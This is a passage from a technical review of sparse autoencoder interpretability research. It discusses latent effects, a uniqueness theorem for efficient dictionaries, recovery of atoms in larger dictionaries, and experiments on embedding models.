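The cosine similarity of two atoms can be a poor measure of how similar their effects are. Suppose activation vectors have two coordinates and the later layers of the network use only the first. The atoms (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) have a cosine of −0.28 but the same effect. The atoms (0.1, 0.995) and (−0.1, 0.995) have a cosine of 0.98 but opposite effects. Any method that matches atoms by cosine would pair the atoms with opposite effects and separate those with the same effect.

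The inputs that activate a latent are no better guide, since Zhang and Wang's latents for "the" and "whose" had similar effects even though they were rarely active together.

A single latent can also have different effects in different texts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured this in Gemma-2-2B in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. They reconstructed an activation vector with and without one latent, ran the rest of the model on both versions, and recorded the difference in the *logits*, the scores the model gives to every possible next token. Removing latent i always moves the reconstruction along the same line, by −zᵢaᵢ, but the direction in which the logits move can vary with the later layers and the rest of the text. For each latent, they collected these differences from up to 64 texts and tested whether the differences pointed the same way.

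They studied two groups of latents. *Value-like* latents help the model recall stored facts, in this case which country a city is in. *Pointer-like* latents are active in tasks where the prompt supplies the answer, such as finding an earlier occurrence of a random sequence of words and copying the word that came next. (They also included a translation task, which needs both the prompt and stored knowledge.)

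Effects in a single direction were rare in both groups. Across three types of SAE, only 25 of the 10,632 value-like latents with enough data had such effects. Between 14 and 36 per cent, depending on the type of SAE, had effects that were confined to a few directions or varied in only a few. Of the 239 selections of pointer-like latents, three had effects in a single direction, three had effects in a few, 74 had diffuse effects, and 159 fitted none of these patterns.

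Yet the pointer-like latents matter to the network. In a task where the prompt assigns labels to groups of words, removing nine latents of the TopK SAE cut the model's accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent. Removing nine others that were active about as often and as strongly left it at 93.6 per cent on average. A latent that helps the model copy a word has to make "apple" more likely in one text and "car" more likely in another, so its effects on the output have almost nothing in common, even though it is a single unit when judged by its role.

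These proportions are rough because they come from one layer of one model, and most of the latents either lacked enough data or fitted no pattern. The value-like group is also very broad. For the ReLU SAE, the selection procedure returned 12,900 latents for a city's country alone, about a fifth of the dictionary. But the finding doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Latents can be similar in direction, in the inputs that activate them or in their effects. These are three different relations, so two dictionaries might agree on one and differ on another.

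### Discovering concepts and acting on them

Practical tests have been discouraging too. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) reviews two large ones. Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and found that those using SAE latents did no better than those using the activation vectors directly. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found that simpler methods were better than SAEs both at detecting a concept and at making a model write about it. Even prompting the model to write about the concept worked better than changing a latent. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority.

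Peng, Movva and colleagues reply that all these tasks start from a concept that the researcher has already named. The researcher can then collect labelled examples or write a prompt. An SAE unsurprisingly adds little in these cases, since its reconstruction contains less information than the original vector. They think SAEs are valuable when nobody knows which concept to look for. For instance, a researcher studying what makes people click on a headline can use an SAE to get a long list of candidate concepts, then check which of them predict clicks. The answer may be a familiar concept, such as surprise, but it counts as unknown because nobody could have specified it beforehand.

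This is a good defence of using SAEs to study headlines. If surprise predicts clicks in fresh data, it hardly matters which dictionary suggested it or whether another run would have divided the concepts differently. Peng, Movva and colleagues also want to use SAEs to find out what concepts a language model represents when it adds two numbers or plans a line of verse. The defence is weaker for this second use because the claim is about the network itself, and the experiments with random networks and random atoms show how easily a plausible list of concepts can arise without the network having learned them. A latent can still suggest what to look for, but the researcher then has to change the activation vector and check whether the model's arithmetic or rhyme changes as the latent's description predicts.

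## A uniqueness theorem for efficient dictionaries and its tests (2026)

A network could have one definite set of features even if SAEs disagree about them. Each SAE might find part of that set and fill its remaining latents with something else. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng and colleagues defend this possibility with a uniqueness theorem and a set of predictions, which they test on two embedding models. These models turn a whole text into a single vector for uses such as search.

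### What makes a dictionary efficient

The theory begins with a postulate. There is a dictionary A of M atoms, each of length one, and every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most K of them with positive weights. The atoms must also be well separated, meaning that

‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for every v with at most 2K non-zero entries, where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. This is the lower half of the restricted isometry property, and it ensures that no vector has two different codes with K atoms.

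The theorem also needs a richness condition. For any K atoms, the codes that use only those atoms must not all fit into a finite number of smaller subspaces. If K is 2, for instance, every pair of atoms, such as red and blue, has to occur together in infinitely many proportions.

Theorem 1 compares A with any rival dictionary that also reconstructs every vector exactly and has well-separated atoms. If k is the rival's description length, then:

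- k cannot be less than K.
- If the rival has fewer than M atoms, k is at least 2K.
- If the rival has M atoms and k equals K, it is A with the atoms in a different order.

Earlier uniqueness theorems covered only the last case.

In the red, blue and purple example, purple is an atom if the only inputs are pure red, pure blue and equal mixtures of the two, because the three-atom dictionary then satisfies the assumptions with K = 1. The smaller dictionary of red and blue needs two atoms for purple, which is exactly 2K. If red and blue instead mix in every proportion, one atom per input is no longer enough, and the atoms are red and blue, with K = 2. The theory's atoms are therefore the units of the shortest exact description, and they need not be simple in meaning.

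The speaker who coined "sidewalktree" saved no words overall and needed two to describe a lone tree. The theorem extends this to whole vocabularies. If a vocabulary can describe every situation in at most K words, one with even one word fewer needs at least 2K words for some situation. Peng and colleagues suggest that a similar pressure might explain why nearly all languages have words for "river", "knee" and "red", though people's similar bodies and surroundings could also explain it.

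Richness is a demanding assumption, because "tennis" never occurs without "sport", and in Leask and colleagues' example of colours and shapes, no object is both a circle and a square. The separation condition also rules out many rival dictionaries in advance, including one of red, blue and purple that uses two atoms at a time. That dictionary fails the condition because three atoms in a plane are linearly dependent, but nothing in SAE training prevents it.

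### How the proof works

Like Hillar and Sommer's proof, this one matches subspaces before it matches single atoms.

1. Any K true atoms span a K-dimensional subspace. The rival has only finitely many sets of k atoms, so by richness one of those sets must span the whole subspace. Hence k is at least K.
2. Now suppose that k is less than 2K, and link each true atom to the rival atoms that represent it. By step 1, any K true atoms have links to fewer than 2K rival atoms in total. Any set of up to 2K true atoms has links to at least as many rival atoms, because the true atoms are independent.
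3. Hall's marriage theorem says that we can give every true atom a rival atom of its own if every set of true atoms, however large, has links to at least as many rival atoms. Peng and colleagues prove that the two conditions in step 2 guarantee this. The rival therefore has at least M atoms.

Step 3 is the new part. Suppose some set of true atoms has links to too few rival atoms, and take a smallest such set. By step 2, it has more than 2K members. Peng and colleagues show how to join 2K + 1 of them into a tree with 2K branches, where each branch stands for a different rival atom linked to both of its ends. Colour these members black and white so that every branch joins a black member to a white one. One colour has at most K members, but these have links to all 2K rival atoms, which contradicts step 2.

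A further theorem covers larger reductions in size. For almost every choice of true directions in d dimensions, an exact rival with M′ atoms (more than d) needs

k ≥ 1 + (d − 1)(M − M′)/M

In 3,072 dimensions, removing a tenth of the atoms would force some input to use at least 309 atoms. Peng and colleagues proved restricted versions of their main theorems themselves, then used AI to prove the final versions. They provide computer-checked proofs in Lean.

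### What a dictionary that is too small should recover

Nobody knows M for a real model, and SAEs reconstruct only approximately. The *recovery principle* deals with both problems. Let p_i be the share of inputs in which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms except the m most common. Suppose an SAE has m latents, uses the correct K, and has an error within a constant factor of the lowest possible. It then recovers every atom for which

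p_i ≥ C·T(m)

where C does not depend on m or M. To recover an atom, the SAE must have an atom that points in nearly the same direction and a latent that is active on nearly the same inputs. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so larger SAEs should recover more and more atoms, starting with the most common.

The theorem assumes that each input has exactly K active atoms, that their strengths vary freely, and that, for any two atoms, each sometimes occurs without the other. It does not require every combination of atoms to occur, so it allows colours that exclude one another.

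The proof starts from the fact that a dictionary of just the m most common atoms would have an error of at most K·T(m), so a well-trained SAE must reconstruct common combinations accurately. It could still use different latents for different parts of the same subspace, but separation forces nearby points to have similar codes, so a latent with a large weight at one point remains active around it. Repeating this argument K times gives a small region where the same K latents are active throughout. These latents must span nearly the same subspace as the true atoms. Intersecting several such subspaces isolates single atoms.

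The guarantee is weak, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i², the guaranteed number of atoms grows only as the square root of m. The constant C is a bigger problem. Its value in the proof exceeds 10³⁰⁰⁰ for K = 32, so no SAE smaller than the true dictionary could realistically meet the condition.

Simulations give better support. Peng and colleagues generated vectors from 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions, with eight active at a time, and trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents. In one setting with the correct k, about 95 per cent of the latents in each smaller SAE had counterparts with similar activity in every larger one. The share fell when k was much too low. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) also reports simulations in which SAEs with fewer latents than there were features reliably represented pairs of features.

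The recovery principle does not address whether an SAE's simple encoder can find codes this good. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) develops a separate theory of atoms and gives conditions under which an SAE with threshold activations can identify them.

### General and specific features together

The recovery principle excludes nested features, so Peng and colleagues prove a separate version for them. They consider families of one parent atom and two child atoms, in which exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. A large enough SAE then has separate latents for the parent and both children, each active on nearly the same inputs as its atom.

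This version does not fix the atoms' directions. By the earlier nesting identity, we can subtract λ times the parent atom from a child atom, for any positive λ, and increase the parent's weight to compensate. Negative λ, which produces absorption, would sometimes give the parent a negative weight, because the theorem allows a child's strength to exceed its parent's by any factor. Absorption therefore causes errors in this setting. If the two strengths stay close to a fixed ratio, as in some of Chanin and colleagues' artificial data, those errors can be small or absent.

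*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. According to its analysis, a dictionary with hierarchical features is unstable unless their directions are perfectly aligned, and absorption stabilises it by making the features mutually exclusive. Both results can hold if they make different assumptions about strengths and objectives. Peng and colleagues fix the number of active atoms, K, at its true value and minimise only the reconstruction error, so a shorter code brings no benefit. Their theorem does not show that ordinary SAE training, where K is unknown, will keep the parent feature.

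### Do the same atoms persist in larger SAEs?

Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on embeddings of about 90 million texts. The embeddings came from gemini-embedding-2 (3,072 dimensions) and llama-embed-nemotron-8b (4,096 dimensions). The SAEs had from 512 to 131,072 latents, and k rose from 32 in the smaller SAEs to 128 in the two largest. An atom is *persistent* if every larger SAE contains a counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

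In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6 per cent of the atoms persisted for Gemini and 69.4 per cent for Nemotron, even though each needed a counterpart in five larger SAEs. Matching latents by activity gave 59.7 and 66.4 per cent. The table shows two further checks for Gemini: retraining at the same size with a new seed, and raising k to 128 in the smaller SAE.

| Latents | Original k | Matched with a new seed | Persistent, original k | Persistent, k = 128 |
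|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 58.7% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 39.3% |

Persistence is substantial in every row, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that larger SAEs split every feature. But with k = 128, it fell in all three Gemini comparisons and in two of the three for Nemotron. The recovery principle uses the same K for every dictionary size, so if 128 were close to the true value, we might expect persistence to be higher when the small SAEs used it. A small dictionary contains fewer of the atoms present in each text, so perhaps it needs a smaller k, but the theorem does not cover that case.

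A cosine of 0.7 also cannot distinguish an atom from a compound. If two atoms are at right angles, an equal mixture of them has a cosine of 0.707 with each, so the mixture would count as persistent if either atom appeared in the larger SAEs. The counterparts in two larger SAEs also need not resemble each other, because two directions that are each 45 degrees from a third can be at right angles.

More common latents were more likely to persist, as the recovery principle predicts. For Gemini SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one about 80 per cent of the time. This supports the theory only modestly, because common latents also receive more training examples, and Song and colleagues had already found that common latents agree more between runs.

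### Different texts and different models

The theory also predicts that SAEs trained on different texts will share the atoms that are common in both. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text, including one from datasets that use Wikipedia and another from datasets that don't. Depending on the pair of collections, 26 to 59 per cent of the atoms matched. The median match for principal components was 1 per cent, and the maximum was 15 per cent.

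Principal components are a weak baseline because a small change in the data can rotate them a long way when the data vary almost equally in two directions. Two SAEs trained on the same texts with different seeds would be a better comparison. At 32,768 latents, only 54.5 per cent of atoms matched between two such runs, so some of the mismatch between collections probably comes from the seed rather than the texts.

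Shared atoms might also reflect patterns in language rather than anything the embedding model has learned. Heap and colleagues found that random networks can produce interpretable latents from text. Two collections of English text also share many words and topics. Peng and colleagues compared their SAEs with principal components but not with SAEs trained on an untrained embedding model.

Comparing the two embedding models does not settle this. At the largest size, about 11,000 latents for Gemini, or 8 per cent, had a counterpart for Nemotron with a correlation of at least 0.7. About 27,000 had one at a threshold of 0.5. Latents for trade tariffs and trigonometric half-angle identities pass only the lower threshold. An earlier version of the work, *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, treats such matches as a fourth successful prediction and as evidence that different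 models share the same features. But both models processed the same texts, so latents that followed the topics of those texts would also match.

### Why a general latent can disappear and return

Peng and colleagues used three sets of labels to test whether SAEs recover general and specific concepts together: the first one or two letters of words, the continents and countries of cities, and the biological classification of species. For each label, they chose the best latent on half of the data and tested it on the other half. At every level, the average F1 score was highest in one of the two largest SAEs. For continents, this worked only when the text included a question about the city's continent.

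Some general latents disappeared at intermediate sizes. The table follows Gemini's best latent for "starts with a" and shows, for each two-letter beginning, the share of words on which it was active.

| Latents | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, separate latents had taken over most of the words starting with "ab", "ap" and "as". Peng and colleagues explain this with a *molecular model*, in which a molecule is a learned direction that combines several atoms. Suppose every input about a pet is about either a cat or a dog. An SAE with one latent for these inputs learns a mixture of "pet", "cat" and "dog" that is active for both animals. With two latents, it learns "pet and cat" and "pet and dog", so no latent is active for pets in general. With three, it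 can learn the atoms "pet", "cat" and "dog" separately, and one latent is again active for all pets.

The third latent helps only if the relative strengths vary. If "pet" always occurs in equal strength with either "cat" or "dog", the two molecules reconstruct every input exactly, with fewer latents in total and fewer active per input than the three separate atoms. Suppose instead that an input has two parts "pet" and one part "cat". If only one latent can be active, the "pet and cat" molecule leaves a squared error of 0.5, while "pet" alone leaves 1. If two can be active, the separate atoms leave no error.

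A k that is too small can therefore produce splitting even when the dictionary is large enough. When Peng and colleagues raised k in the smaller SAEs to match the largest, the "a" latent was no longer temporarily lost. This result is better evidence about k than about dictionary size, and it agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that SAEs with too few active latents mix correlated features.

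*HiPACE* (2026) also derives a threshold in the number of active units at which the better code for a family changes from a shared parent direction to separate directions for the children. In its experiments, changing activation vectors along parent directions and along child directions had comparable effects on the model's scores for the parent category, so the effect belonged to the family's subspace rather than to one parent atom.

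The molecular model may also explain why Templeton and colleagues found that latents for several San Francisco landmarks had similar directions. Each latent would be a molecule that includes a shared atom for the city. Such clusters should disappear with enough latents and a large enough k. Among Gemini's atoms for words starting with "a", the median cosine similarity fell from 0.144 at 32,768 latents to 0.008 at 131,072, although k also doubled.

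However, *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and Flint, 2026) found that TopK latents in crowded regions of the dictionary were more likely than isolated ones to recur with a new seed. If crowded latents are often molecules, then molecules can recur reliably across runs of the same size and k, and recurrence with a new seed does not show that a latent is an atom.

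### Which disagreements are real

Some of the conflict with earlier work arises because Leask and colleagues measured how much of a larger SAE is new, while Peng and colleagues measured how much of a smaller one is kept in a larger one. The 2,974 persistent atoms in the 4,096-latent Gemini SAE make up 73 per cent of that SAE but would account for only 2 per cent of the largest. Most of a large dictionary can therefore be new even if it keeps nearly everything from a small one.

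The results on seeds agree fairly well with *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, which reports that often fewer than half of features recur across seeds. At 32,768 latents, 54.5 per cent recurred, which is not far above that. The theory can explain the features that did not recur as atoms too rare for the SAE to recover, but Peng and colleagues did not repeat the largest SAEs with new seeds.

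Researchers disagree about whether larger dictionaries eventually stop producing compounds. Leask and colleagues rebuilt a large SAE's latents, such as the one for Einstein, from a smaller set of directions. Peng and colleagues did the reverse, rebuilding a 4,096-latent SAE's latent for "transform" from 17 latents in the largest SAE, including ones for the Transformers franchise and electrical transformers. The 17 latents accounted for 95 per cent of its squared length, far more than random directions would. But they used the largest SAE's latents as stand-ins for atoms, so the decomposition cannot show that those latents have no parts, and a still larger SAE might divide them.

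Peng and colleagues could accept that the Einstein latent is a compound and attribute this to too small a k. To test this explanation, researchers would need to increase dictionary size and k separately on the same network and check whether compounds become rarer. The same test would also help explain absorption. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that average absorption rates reach about 0.35 and rise with dictionary size and sparsity. Peng and colleagues, however, found better recovery of general concepts at their largest dictionary sizes, where k was also highest.

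The theory has a similar gap for curved concepts. Peng and colleagues selected 12 month-related latents and showed that the activations of these latents alone reproduce the circular arrangement of dates, so a sparse dictionary can represent a circle. But the texts name the months, which gives the SAE natural places to divide the circle. For points spread evenly around it, many rotated dictionaries would fit equally well.

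Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenges a more basic assumption, that networks store features in superposition. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi quotes Cammarata's claim that researchers misread the original evidence and that neurons themselves are the readable units. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" had one main function. If this holds up, it would reduce the need for a learned dictionary but would not contradict Theorem 1, which applies only if a suitable dictionary exists.

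Using embedding models also limits what the experiments can show about a network's own concepts. The vectors are the models' final outputs, so there is no later processing in which to test whether two matching atoms have the same effect. This test would be possible in the inner layers of a text generator, which Peng and colleagues suggest studying next. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) applies such a test to the image network DINOv2 and treats a similar direction and an equal effect on the output as separate requirements for a match. The share of matched pairs that passed the output test rose from layer 6 to layer 11, so agreement between two dictionaries' effects can depend on the layer.
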